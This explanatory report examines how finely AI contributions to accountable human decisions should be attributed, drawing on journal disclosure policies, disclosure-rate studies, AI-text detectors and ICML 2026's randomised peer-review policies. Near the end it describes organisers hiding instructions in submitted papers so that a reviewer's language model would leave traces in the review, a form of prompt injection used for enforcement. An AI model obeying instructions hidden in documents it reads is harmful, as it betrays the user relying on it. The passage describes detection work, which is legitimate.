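# Which AI contributions to an accountable human decision must be attributed, and how finely

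## What it means to attribute an AI contribution to a decision

Attributing an AI contribution means stating what an AI system, rather than a person, supplied to a piece of work. This matters most when someone has to answer for the result. Judges, doctors, auditors, journal authors and peer reviewers now often reach a conclusion with a language model's help, or reach it alone and have the model write it up. Journals, courts, hospitals and regulators have responded with rules about what these people must declare or keep on file. Some rules require only the product's name, while others require details such as the task it did, the sentences it wrote, or even the prompts the person typed.

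An *accountable decision* is one for which a named person or body must give reasons and can face a sanction. The *decision-maker* is the person who signs it and answers for it. The *overseer* is whoever checks it, such as an editor, court, regulator, inspector, or hospital. An *AI contribution* is anything an AI system supplied that entered the decision or its reasons, including ideas that the human then put into words. Such ideas are harder to attribute because they leave no mark on the wording.

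AI has *undue influence* on a decision when its output changes the decision in a way the decision-maker did not examine or cannot defend. Influence alone is not a fault under this definition. A tax inspector who takes a decisive point from a model, checks it against the accounts and can explain it has probably made a better decision than she would have made alone. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a related problem, "unowned judgment", which is an evaluation or decision that AI has shaped and for which no accountable person can answer. The two usually occur together, but not always. If an inspector would have reached the same result anyway but pastes in an AI-generated justification she does not understand, the judgment is unowned even though the AI did not change the outcome.

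### Four duties that rules run together

A *disclosure* is a statement to others that someone used AI. A *certification* is a statement that a person has checked the work. *Attribution* ties the AI to something in particular, such as one objection or one paragraph. A *record* is material, such as drafts, prompts and logs, that the decision-maker keeps for later inspection but does not publish. A person can do any one of these without the others. For example, a lawyer can certify every citation in a brief without mentioning AI, and a company can log every prompt without disclosing that it used AI.

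A Canadian immigration refusal of February 2026, which Powell (2026) recounted in the Jamaica Gleaner, shows what happens when an institution does two of the four. The applicant, Kémy Adé, was a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, working at McMaster University. The refusal was based on her job duties, but the letter listed them as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. According to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which cited the Toronto Star, the department said in an added notice that generative AI had supported the processing, that an officer had verified all generated content, and that AI had not made or recommended the decision.

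The department disclosed and certified, but apart from the blanket denial at the end, it attributed nothing. Adé could not tell whether the list of duties came from a model, another applicant's file or a clerk's mistake. Her lawyer believes that AI invented the list. He also said he would love to see what the officer saw, which amounts to asking for the record.

### Four levels of detail

Attribution can be coarse or fine. At *tool level*, the decision-maker names the system. At *task level*, she states what task it did. At *passage level*, she identifies which parts of the text it produced. At *prompt level*, she provides her prompts and the system's responses.

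An invented case shows the differences. A grants officer at a public heritage fund refuses a small museum's application for money to digitise a collection of glass-plate negatives. Her stated reason is that the county archive has already scanned them.

In version A, she has read the application and leans towards funding it. She pastes it into the fund's AI assistant and asks for the main weaknesses. The output includes the claim that the county archive has already done the proposed work, which had not occurred to her. She rejects the application for that reason and writes the whole rejection letter herself.

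In version B, she knows the county archive's catalogue, spots the duplication on first reading, decides to refuse and drafts a blunt letter. Then she asks the assistant to make the letter clearer and kinder. It rewords every sentence but does not change her reason for refusing.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel et al., 2026) opens with a similar pair of cases. One student types a whole essay around a thesis that the AI proposed, while another dictates every goal and uses the model as a typist. According to the paper, an instructor currently has no way to tell the two apart. The grants officer would honestly declare the following.

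| Level | Version A: the model supplied the objection | Version B: the model polished the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | "I used the fund's AI assistant in this case." | "I used the fund's AI assistant in this case." |
| Task | "I used it to look for weaknesses in the application." | "I used it to edit the language of this letter." |
| Passage | "This letter contains no AI text." | "AI reworded the whole of this letter." |
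| Prompt | The application, her request for weaknesses, and a reply that names the county archive | Her finished draft with the reason already in it, her request for a kinder tone, and the reworded letter |

Tool-level disclosure is identical for the two versions, so the museum learns nothing from it about what happened in either. Passage-level disclosure is accurate for both versions but misleading. It marks none of the letter as AI text in version A, where the model supplied the ground for refusal, and all of it in version B, where the officer decided alone. An overseer with time to check only one letter in ten would choose B and skip A, so for finding undue influence in this pair, passage-level disclosure is worse than none.

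The task-level statements each describe their version roughly right in one sentence, but they depend on the officer describing the job accurately, and the words for these jobs are imprecise. Suppose she had asked the assistant only for a summary, which mentions the county archive in passing, and the objection occurs to her as she reads. "I used it to summarise the application" would be honest and sound harmless. Kim and colleagues call this indirect influence, where one party's output gives the other the material for a new requirement. They sampled 30 requirements that users had written in real conversations with chatbots, and found that in 60 percent the assistant had influenced the user through something it produced, such as a draft, that the user then reacted to. The sample is small and covers programming, planning and writing, so the figure does not carry over to grants offices, but it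 suggests that the summary case is ordinary. A summary can also influence her by what it omits. If it leaves out the museum's best argument, only attribution that includes the full exchange will reveal that, and only to an overseer who also reads the application.

Prompt-level disclosure exposes most of this, but it is long, it may contain the applicant's confidential material, and somebody has to read it. It also leaves out anything the officer did outside her exchange with the model. In version A, whether the influence was undue depends on whether she opened the county archive's catalogue before she refused, and the exchange doesn't show that.

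### What attribution is for

Which level an overseer should want depends on the purpose, and rule-makers seldom say which purpose they have in mind.

One purpose of attribution is to catch errors. Language models sometimes produce false statements and cite works that do not exist. When a person copies these into a document, a checker can use passage-level marks to decide which sentences to test first. The marks don't help once the person rephrases the output. If the county archive had scanned a different photographer's plates, the mistake in version A would be unmarked because the officer typed that sentence herself. Anyone who looked up the catalogue would find the mistake, with or without attribution. Tool-level disclosure also helps a little: if the fund later learns that one release of the assistant makes mistakes about archive catalogues, it can find the files to recheck.

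Placing blame takes little detail at first, because the officer who signed is answerable for the decision. Later questions need more. Checking whether she used an approved system for a permitted job requires attribution at the tool and task level, and an investigator deciding whether the fund or the vendor shares the fault would want the exchange itself. Ye cautions that even a complete trace cannot settle who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI does harm, because that depends on the obligations of the particular setting.

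Credit matters a great deal to an author or a journalist but little to someone who writes refusal letters. Passage-level attribution works well for crediting prose, but it again misses ideas, so a task-level statement is better for those.

To detect the AI's influence, an overseer needs attribution at the task level or finer, because versions A and B look the same at any coarser level. Prompt-level material is better evidence, and software that traces ideas through a conversation can help to sort it. None of this shows what the officer thought before she asked the AI. That requires a before-and-after record, which stores her judgement before she sees the AI output and again afterwards.

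Ye would have an institution identify the judgments that matter and require a person who can explain each one, endorse it, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting it. The institution would not need to keep every prompt. A model's criticism is then acceptable if the human has assessed it independently and can defend it. This seems right about what makes influence undue, but it leaves a gap in oversight because the overseer still has to know which judgments to question. An officer with a week to prepare can usually defend a reason she never examined when she signed. An overseer who knew that the duplication point came from the model would ask about the catalogue first.

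### Why a signature does not settle who decided

Attribution is necessary because the signature on a letter establishes who answers for a decision but doesn't prove that the signer made it. People were signing decisions made by others before language models existed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named one way the gap arises. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the crew, trained largely to monitor automation, misread a recoverable stall. American news outlets blamed the pilots in their headlines. US regulation makes the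 pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. In Elish's words, "control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly". A closer parallel to a signed letter is a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the driver would "sign off" on each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal.

Elish limits the concept to public perceptions of blame, leaving legal liability aside, and notes that it does not fit every automated system. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer, partly because months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The concept also does not fit the grants officer in version A, who deserves the blame she gets because she could open the catalogue and had time to do so. It would fit an officer to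 whom the fund gave three hundred files a week and a machine-made ranking, though her signature would look the same.

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled for the scholarly organisations that sued. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, directed the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, in the cuts, but the termination letters bore his signature. The plaintiffs alleged in *Am Council of Learned Socs. v. McDonald* (2026) that McDonald told his staff that DOGE had written the letters and that he did not know how many grants they covered. The Authors Guild, also a plaintiff, reports that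 a DOGE official fed thousands of grant descriptions to ChatGPT with one standard prompt to generate the reasons for termination. If these accounts are correct, McDonald signed the letters, DOGE staff chose the grants to cut, and ChatGPT supplied the reasons. The letters did not disclose this division of roles. The plaintiffs learned of the ChatGPT prompt through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence.

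European law has a test for when an automated system's contribution counts as the decision itself. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, a lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

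Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court held that when a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, since SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank generally did not have one to give. The officer in version A is in much the same position as the bank. She can pass the model's objection on to the museum, but she cannot say why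 the model raised it.

It is uncertain how far the ruling reaches beyond credit scoring. It concerns profiles built from personal data, and a chatbot's remark about a museum's negatives is not such a profile. Still, DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reported that Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit scoring with AI systems on the day of the judgment, noting that organisations often use these systems to prepare decisions in the same way. Courts have also reached the opposite conclusion on different facts. In Haghshenas v Canada, which the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* discusses, a man argued that AI had helped to refuse his work permit through Chinook, a program that officers use to view files. The judge found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. According to the immigration department,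 Chinook makes no recommendations, so the officer had no output to draw on.

SCHUFA lost this point because of how often banks refused applicants with low scores. The grants fund could compute a similar figure by counting how often it rejects an application after its assistant objects. It would need records from hundreds of files, and no single letter could provide the figure, however detailed its disclosure.

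## Authors' statements in journals and conference papers

Researchers who publish a scientific paper decide what their evidence shows, and they answer for it. A journal can correct or retract the paper, and a university can investigate them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, makes agreement to be accountable one of its four conditions of authorship. In January 2026 it added a section on AI, Section V, to those recommendations (ICMJE, 2026).

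### What the rules require

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* (Section V.A) recommends that journals require authors to state at submission whether they used AI-assisted technology, such as a chatbot or an image creator, to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. Within the paper, ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* places descriptions of AI writing help in the acknowledgments, and descriptions of AI use for data collection, analysis or figure-making in the methods section.

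The amount of detail required also depends on how AI was used. For most uses, ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the introduction to Section V, requires only the name of the tool and its purpose. When authors used AI to conduct the study itself, ICMJE's *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* calls for enough detail to let someone else repeat the procedure, including the tool's version and, where applicable, the prompts. ICMJE does not ask authors to identify which passages AI wrote.

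ICMJE's Section V.A contains no exemptions, so read literally, it requires an author who had a chatbot fix her commas to disclose this in two places. Failure to disclose may call for corrective action and can, in some circumstances, count as misconduct. The rule is also broad enough to cover ideas, since a hypothesis that a model suggested surely played a part in producing the work. But ICMJE specifies where in the paper to disclose help with writing and data, not ideas, so an author who took her main argument from a chatbot has to decide for herself where to disclose it.

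The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society behind many computer science conferences, allows authors to use generative AI to create content, but they must fully disclose this in the paper and should disclose when in doubt (policy reproduced in Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*). *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites ACM's policy as an example of those that cover everything beyond edits to language alone. ACM also offers a model sentence, in which ChatGPT generated sections of the work "including text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." Readers learn almost nothing from this sentence if an author copies it unchanged, because the list covers nearly everything a paper contains.

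Springer Nature, the publisher of Nature, exempts AI-assisted copy-editing, meaning improvements to the readability, style, grammar and tone of text that a human wrote. Under such a rule, the grants officer in version B, who had a model soften her finished letter, would have nothing to declare. That is sensible if the purpose is to detect influence, because her reasons were her own. But it is hard to know where editing stops. A model told to make a paragraph clearer may change "was associated with fewer falls" to "reduced falls", which is a different scientific claim. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, who wants publishers to drop exemptions for "light editing" for this reason.

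The JAMA Network, which publishes the Journal of the American Medical Association and its sister journals, now exempts some uses of AI from disclosure and bans others. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) announced the revised policy in August. According to Editage, which sells editing services to authors, authors need not disclose standard grammar and spelling checks if a human drafted the text. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) lists material that authors should not generate with AI, including references, opinion pieces and letters to the editor. A ban makes some sense for opinion pieces, which are meant to express the author's own judgement, but editors will find it no easier to enforce than a disclosure rule.

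A few rules require finer detail. For journals that use American Medical Association style, the disclosure format in HMSOM Library's *Using AI in Preparing Your Manuscript* includes the dates of use and the portions of the manuscript on which the author used AI. The Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Disclosure Form* (2026) has a yes-or-no row for each of five areas, the first of which is "Concept (topic, scope, outline)". Of the rules described here, only this form includes a direct question about ideas.

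Journals differ on where authors should disclose AI use. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* covers 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals, of which 29 had an AI policy and 28 required disclosure. Eleven asked for the statement in the methods section and four in a section of its own, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or didn't specify a place.

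### How many authors declare AI use

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70 percent of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. They then searched for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections of a sample of full-text papers. Of the 75,172 sampled papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1 percent) disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Estimated AI use grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy.

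Wang objected to how the study handled the timing of policies and measured disclosure. *Reply to Wang* (He and Bu, 2026) answers that the study was meant to assess whether the policies as a whole had produced restraint or public transparency, not to estimate the effect of each journal's policy. The data support that narrower claim. But the study lacked the date when each journal adopted its rule, so some of the papers without a disclosure may be older than the rule they appear to break.

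For *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles in the journal JAMA Network Open, from January 2022 to March 2025, for the names of common language models. Fifteen articles, or 0.2 percent, disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing.

Disclosure rates are higher on the forms that authors fill in when they submit a paper. BMJ Group, publisher of the British Medical Journal, has required submitting authors to disclose and describe AI use since April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that authors declared AI use for 1,431 (5.7 percent) of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors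 Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found declarations for 2,257 (2.7 percent) of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The share rose from 1.6 to 4.2 percent over that time. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) cites a figure of 3.3 percent from the JAMA Network's later research letter.

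Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to search for disclosure statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. They found statements in 64 percent of the ICLR papers and 40 percent of the EMNLP papers.

| Study | Papers | Where authors could declare AI use | Share that did |
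|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published since 2023, many journals | Methods or acknowledgments | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 published in JAMA Network Open, 2022–2025 | Acknowledgments | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submitted to JAMA Network journals, 2023–2025 | Questions at submission | 2.7% (3.3% in the later letter) |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submitted to BMJ Group journals, 2024 | Mandatory question at submission | 5.7% |
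| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025 | Main text or submission checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submitted to ICLR 2026 | Separate section of the manuscript | 64% |

Part of this spread comes from where the researchers looked. In the two studies that cover JAMA Network Open, authors declared AI use for 4.1 percent of submissions, but only 0.2 percent of published articles mentioned it. The comparison is rough, because Wolfrath and colleagues, who counted the published articles, started before ChatGPT existed and left out uses such as writing code. But even if all fifteen articles they found fell in the second half of their period, and only half of the declarations at submission concerned writing, the rates would still be about 2 percent of submissions and 0.4 percent of articles. Perhaps the journal accepts a smaller share of the papers that declare AI, the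 search missed some tools, or many declarations are never published.

Prompting also matters. Many authors in He and Bu's sample had to remember a rule and decide to add a sentence, whereas ICLR encouraged a separate disclosure section and EMNLP let authors answer in a checklist. But prompting can't fully explain the differences, because BMJ Group made the question mandatory and only 5.7 percent of its authors disclosed AI use. The BMJ manuscripts are about a year older than the ICLR ones, and Mohapatra and Pruthi cite evidence that computer scientists are more open than other researchers to using AI and to disclosing it. Authors may also interpret the question differently. *Author AI Disclosure*, the JAMA Network researchers' reply to a reader's letter, suggests that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose.

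AlFayyad and colleagues think authors are probably under-reporting AI use, since 50 to 76 percent of researchers in recent surveys reported using AI. But those surveys covered AI use in research generally, and researchers who use AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript. The surveys therefore cannot show how many papers without a statement on AI use should have included one.

### What text detectors add

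Detectors are programs that estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran one on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of their employer, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It flagged 23 percent of the abstracts from 2024 and 10 percent of the methods sections. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes Nature's report that fewer than 25 percent of authors disclosed their AI use, although AACR required it. In a further AACR analysis of 7,177 manuscripts from the first half of 2025, the detector flagged 36 percent of the abstracts, while authors declared AI use in 9 percent of submissions. Since 9 is a quarter of 36, the "25 percent" is probably the ratio of declarations to flags rather than a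 share of all authors.

At JAMA Network Open, an AI-text detector flagged 195 articles, of which only six (3.1 percent) disclosed AI help with the writing. He and Bu estimate that in early 2025 there were 40 papers with statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed AI use.

Detectors miss some AI-written text and wrongly flag some human-written text. Researchers can measure false alarms by running a detector on text written before ChatGPT. AACR's detector wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 such abstracts, or 0.22 percent. Wolfrath and colleagues used a different detector, which flagged up to 2.2 percent of a month's articles before language models were in wide use. Some of the 195 are therefore probably false alarms, but false alarms cannot explain a rise to 11.3 percent by March 2025.

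Misses are harder to measure because the test requires text known to contain AI writing. Wolfrath and colleagues used the fifteen articles whose authors had disclosed AI writing, and the detector missed nine of them. Those authors may have used AI too lightly to reach the detector's threshold of 10 percent AI text. Fifteen articles are too few for a reliable miss rate, but a clean result does not prove that authors used no AI.

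None of these methods can distinguish polishing from invention, which is the more serious limit for attribution. Evanko and Di Natale could not tell text that a model had written from text that it had translated or edited, and He and Bu report the same problem. The ratio of 40 to 1 is therefore not a rate of rule-breaking, because it includes people who had a model tidy their English under a policy that exempts this. A detector would also pass a paper whose central idea came from a chatbot if the authors wrote every sentence themselves, just as it would pass the grants officer's letter in version A.

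### What readers want declared and what authors declare

Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer science researchers about which uses of AI need disclosing. Respondents rated each of 21 research tasks from 1 (no need to disclose) to 5 (always necessary) under three conditions: the question did not mention human involvement, the author led the work and checked the output closely, or the AI did most of the work under loose supervision. Mohapatra and Pruthi recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, so people who already had opinions about disclosure are probably over-represented.

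The mean rating was 2.95, close to the middle of the scale, and opinions varied widely. Generating synthetic data sets scored highest, at 4.02, and proposing new hypotheses scored 3.54. Formatting references and suggesting a title scored near the bottom. Idea generation scored only 2.86, which surprised the researchers, but that category combines proposing hypotheses with finding relevant literature, which scored 2.46.

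To separate the influences on a rating, they fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + effect of the task + effect of human involvement + the respondent's general tendency to rate high or low + error

Low human involvement added 0.49 points and high involvement subtracted 0.44, compared with not mentioning human involvement. Respondents cared about both who had done the thinking and the type of task.

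Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that conferences repeat the survey and use each task's mean rating to decide whether disclosure is mandatory (3.5 or more), recommended (from 2.5 up to 3.5) or optional (below 2.5). In their own data, disclosure would be mandatory for three tasks: generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models or frameworks, and proposing new hypotheses. It would be recommended for thirteen, including writing code and drafting parts of the paper, and optional for five, including editing for readability.

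These tiers do not account for human involvement, although the survey showed that it matters. Translating a paper scores 3.31, which puts it in the recommended tier. If a model translated the paper with little checking, the average shift would raise the score to about 3.8, in the mandatory tier. If the author stayed firmly in charge, proposing hypotheses would fall from the mandatory tier to the recommended one, at about 3.1. A conference could ask authors to grade their own involvement, but an author whom a model has unduly influenced would have trouble doing so accurately. The cut-offs are also based on what researchers say they want to know, which may differ from what would help an editor find a bad claim.

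Authors declare nearly the reverse of what the respondents wanted. Among papers with a statement, 96.5 percent at ICLR and 81.4 percent at EMNLP mentioned editing the text, while 2.1 and 2.5 percent mentioned synthetic data. The pattern is similar in medicine. Of the authors who declared AI use to BMJ Group, 87 percent had used it to improve their writing and 3.1 percent to collect or analyse data. Some of this must reflect how people actually use AI. But 71 percent of respondents also wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, and authors did so in only 23 percent of ICLR statements and 2 percent of EMNLP statements.

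One three-paragraph statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. According to it, a language model helped with phrasing, grammar and flow but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and the authors take full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspected that the papers had authors in common, but ruled that out. A detector classified the statement as AI-generated. Presumably some authors asked a chatbot to write their disclosure, or copied it from someone who had.

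This boilerplate disclosure includes every detail that the survey respondents expected. It may be accurate for many of the 95 papers, since plenty of researchers use a model only for grammar, but an editor cannot tell which papers those are. The 95 exact copies make up under 1 percent of the 12,577 ICLR statements, but this count excludes any copies that authors reworded.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose another template as the remedy. Authors would fill in which of the mandatory tasks they used AI for, which they did not, and which do not apply, and then describe how they checked the output. Reviewers would see the mandatory tasks in a separate field of the submission checklist. An overseer has good reason to want statements of what AI was not used for, although the survey respondents cared least about them. An author who got her hypothesis from a model would have to admit it or sign a false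 statement. A journal can sanction a false statement more easily than an omission, which the author can always blame on forgetting.

### Better forms and smaller units

Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested whether a form improves authors' disclosures of AI use. Their tool, DAISY, asks authors about their AI use and composes a statement from the answers. They based it on publishers' policies, 100 recent publications and design sessions with 11 academics. In the test, 31 authors wrote disclosures with and without DAISY. The DAISY statements were on average 127 characters longer, roughly one extra sentence, and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors preferred DAISY's statements when they could edit them, and using the form did not make them less comfortable about disclosing.

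A statement can cover every stage of the research and still be wrong about one of them, and no list of questions will identify an AI suggestion that the author now remembers as her own idea. Among the participants, academics who study human-computer interaction imagined detailed logs of AI use, while the others wanted a quick way to comply with the policies.

In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) discuss attribution in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, where AI has recently contributed to several results. Where contributions are distinct enough to separate, they want authors to attribute them by substantive component, such as a counterexample, a construction or a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one). A short lemma may deserve prominent disclosure if it removed the main obstacle to the theorem, but passage-level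 marking would flag only three lines in a forty-page paper. They see no use in a percentage of AI contribution, because the hours spent, the words written and the originality of the ideas would each give a different number.

They also have authors report where a component came from separately from who checked it, much like the distinction between attribution and certification. A lemma supplied by AI remains an AI-assisted contribution after the authors have verified it. A human proof that relies on an unchecked AI lemma is, as a whole, unchecked. Their scale for checking the reasoning has four levels, from lowest to highest: no complete check, a check by the authors, a check by an independent expert, and formal verification, in which software confirms each step.

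Mahdavifar and Beirami proved the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which limits how much a single bit computed from a random string can reveal about a noisy copy of that string. They disclosed that AI systems had produced the proof under their high-level direction. The same paper extends the problem to several bits, and for that part they chose the constructions and interpreted the evidence themselves. The unit of attribution matters here because a single description of AI's role, applied to the whole paper, would be wrong about one of the two parts.

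In another case, Papailiopoulos used AI agents to find bounds on how much information can pass through a channel that randomly deletes bits. He disclosed that the agents had developed arguments, reviewed proofs and drafted the manuscript. In a separate account, he said that he did not fully understand the proof, and Tian and Narayanan treat the result as provisional for that reason. Signing a claim that one cannot fully defend comes close to undue influence as defined earlier, and someone who read only the formal disclosure could have missed that he did not fully understand the proof.

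Most disclosures contain less than this. In at least ten of the cases they discuss, Tian and Narayanan could not tell from the public account whether the model had answered a direct prompt or worked through a long exchange with the researchers. They also acknowledge that component-level attribution has a limit, since after weeks of back-and-forth nobody may be able to say who contributed a particular lemma. In that case they accept a general account of who did what.

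### Whether an editor could detect influence on a claim

In a hypothetical trial, moving a blood-pressure tablet from morning to evening does not reduce falls in care homes overall. The lead author pastes her draft into a chatbot and asks how to make the discussion more interesting. The chatbot suggests looking separately at ten groups of residents, such as women, people with diabetes and people over 85. She runs all ten comparisons in her own statistics software, finds fewer falls with evening dosing among the over-85s, and rewrites the paper around that result.

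Her acknowledgment, "We used a chatbot to help write the discussion," describes AI use at the task level, and she believes it is accurate. She mentions no AI in the methods section because she did the analysis herself. The editor has seen thousands of similar statements and has no reason to connect this one with the main finding. Mohapatra and Pruthi's mandatory tier would cover the model's suggestion if she recognised it as "proposing new hypotheses", but she could just as easily classify it as drafting. The "Concept" row on the Cleveland Clinic form might remind her of the suggestion, though she settled the trial's topic and scope long before she opened the chatbot.

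A component-level statement would be more useful: "A language model suggested the analysis by age on which our main conclusion rests." An editor who read that would probably ask what else the model had suggested. The answer matters because, even if the timing of the tablet makes no difference to anyone, each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false positive at the usual significance threshold. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The exchange with the chatbot would show all ten suggestions, but ICMJE requires authors to report prompts only when they used AI to conduct the study, and she could reasonably think that she had not.

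An editor can also catch this error without relying on AI disclosure. ICMJE already tells authors to distinguish planned analyses from exploratory ones, and medical journals expect researchers to register trial plans publicly. Comparing the paper with the registered plan would show that the analysis by age was unplanned, regardless of whether the idea came from a chatbot, a colleague or the author. For a clinical trial, this is a better check than any of the disclosure rules. A theoretical paper or an opinion-led review usually has no registered plan, so the editor has little besides the author's statement to show where the argument came from.

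## AI in peer review: the ICML 2026 rules

Peer reviewers read a submitted paper, describe its strengths and faults, and recommend whether a journal or conference should accept it. Someone else usually makes the final decision, but relies heavily on the reviewers' scores and objections. The review is itself an accountable decision.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned AI in reviewing in 2025. For 2026, it used two rules at once and randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one or the other. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this experiment. The conference had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers.

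### Two rules for one conference

Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use language models at any stage, except incidentally in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could use a model to understand the paper, explore related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to judge the paper's quality, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything they submitted.

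The permissive policy also prohibited reviewers from asking a chatbot to summarise the paper. The conference organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that such summaries would undermine the aim of keeping human assessment at the centre. ICML suggests that reviewers write their own summary, criticisms and overall judgement outside the chatbot, and return to it only for polishing.

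A rule that permits AI use by task can miss how much the AI influenced the decision. Suppose a reviewer on the permissive policy is assessing a new method for forecasting floods on rivers without gauges. She asks a chatbot for related work and overlaps, which ICML allows. It names a 2023 paper and says its method is essentially the same. She lowers her originality rating, changes her recommendation from weak accept to weak reject, and writes the objection in her own words. She has followed the policy, but her main reason for rejecting the paper came from the chatbot, and that influence was undue if she never opened the 2023 paper.

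The organisers chose two policies because reviewers disagreed. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered a survey, about 40 percent strongly preferred a ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive rule. Agarwal and colleagues knew that allowing polishing would rule out some tools for detecting AI text and so make enforcement harder. They also admitted that they could not realistically enforce some parts of the permissive policy, such as the requirement to use only models that protect confidential papers.

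### Assignment and enforcement

Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper or allow either policy, and 29 percent required it. Authors who required it and were also reviewers had to be willing to review without AI. Among reviewers, 16 percent preferred the conservative policy, 34 percent preferred the permissive one and half would accept either. ICML gave each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. A paper whose authors allowed the permissive policy could still go to some reviewers working without AI.

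Only the reviewer could see which policy applied to them. It was hidden from the authors and from the area chair, the senior researcher who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision. The review form in ICML's reviewer instructions required reviewers to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy, but had no field for saying whether or how they had used AI. The area chair therefore had less information than even a tool-level disclosure would provide. In the flood case, the chair would see a confident objection about novelty but no sign that a chatbot had raised it.

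To find violations of the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted papers. If a reviewer gave a paper to a language model, these instructions could leave traces in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review as a condition of submitting. ICML rejected their 497 submissions, about 2 percent of all papers, without further review. It also deleted the reviews that broke the ban, and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews broke it.

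The offence was using AI at all, so nobody had to establish whether a model had changed a recommendation. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

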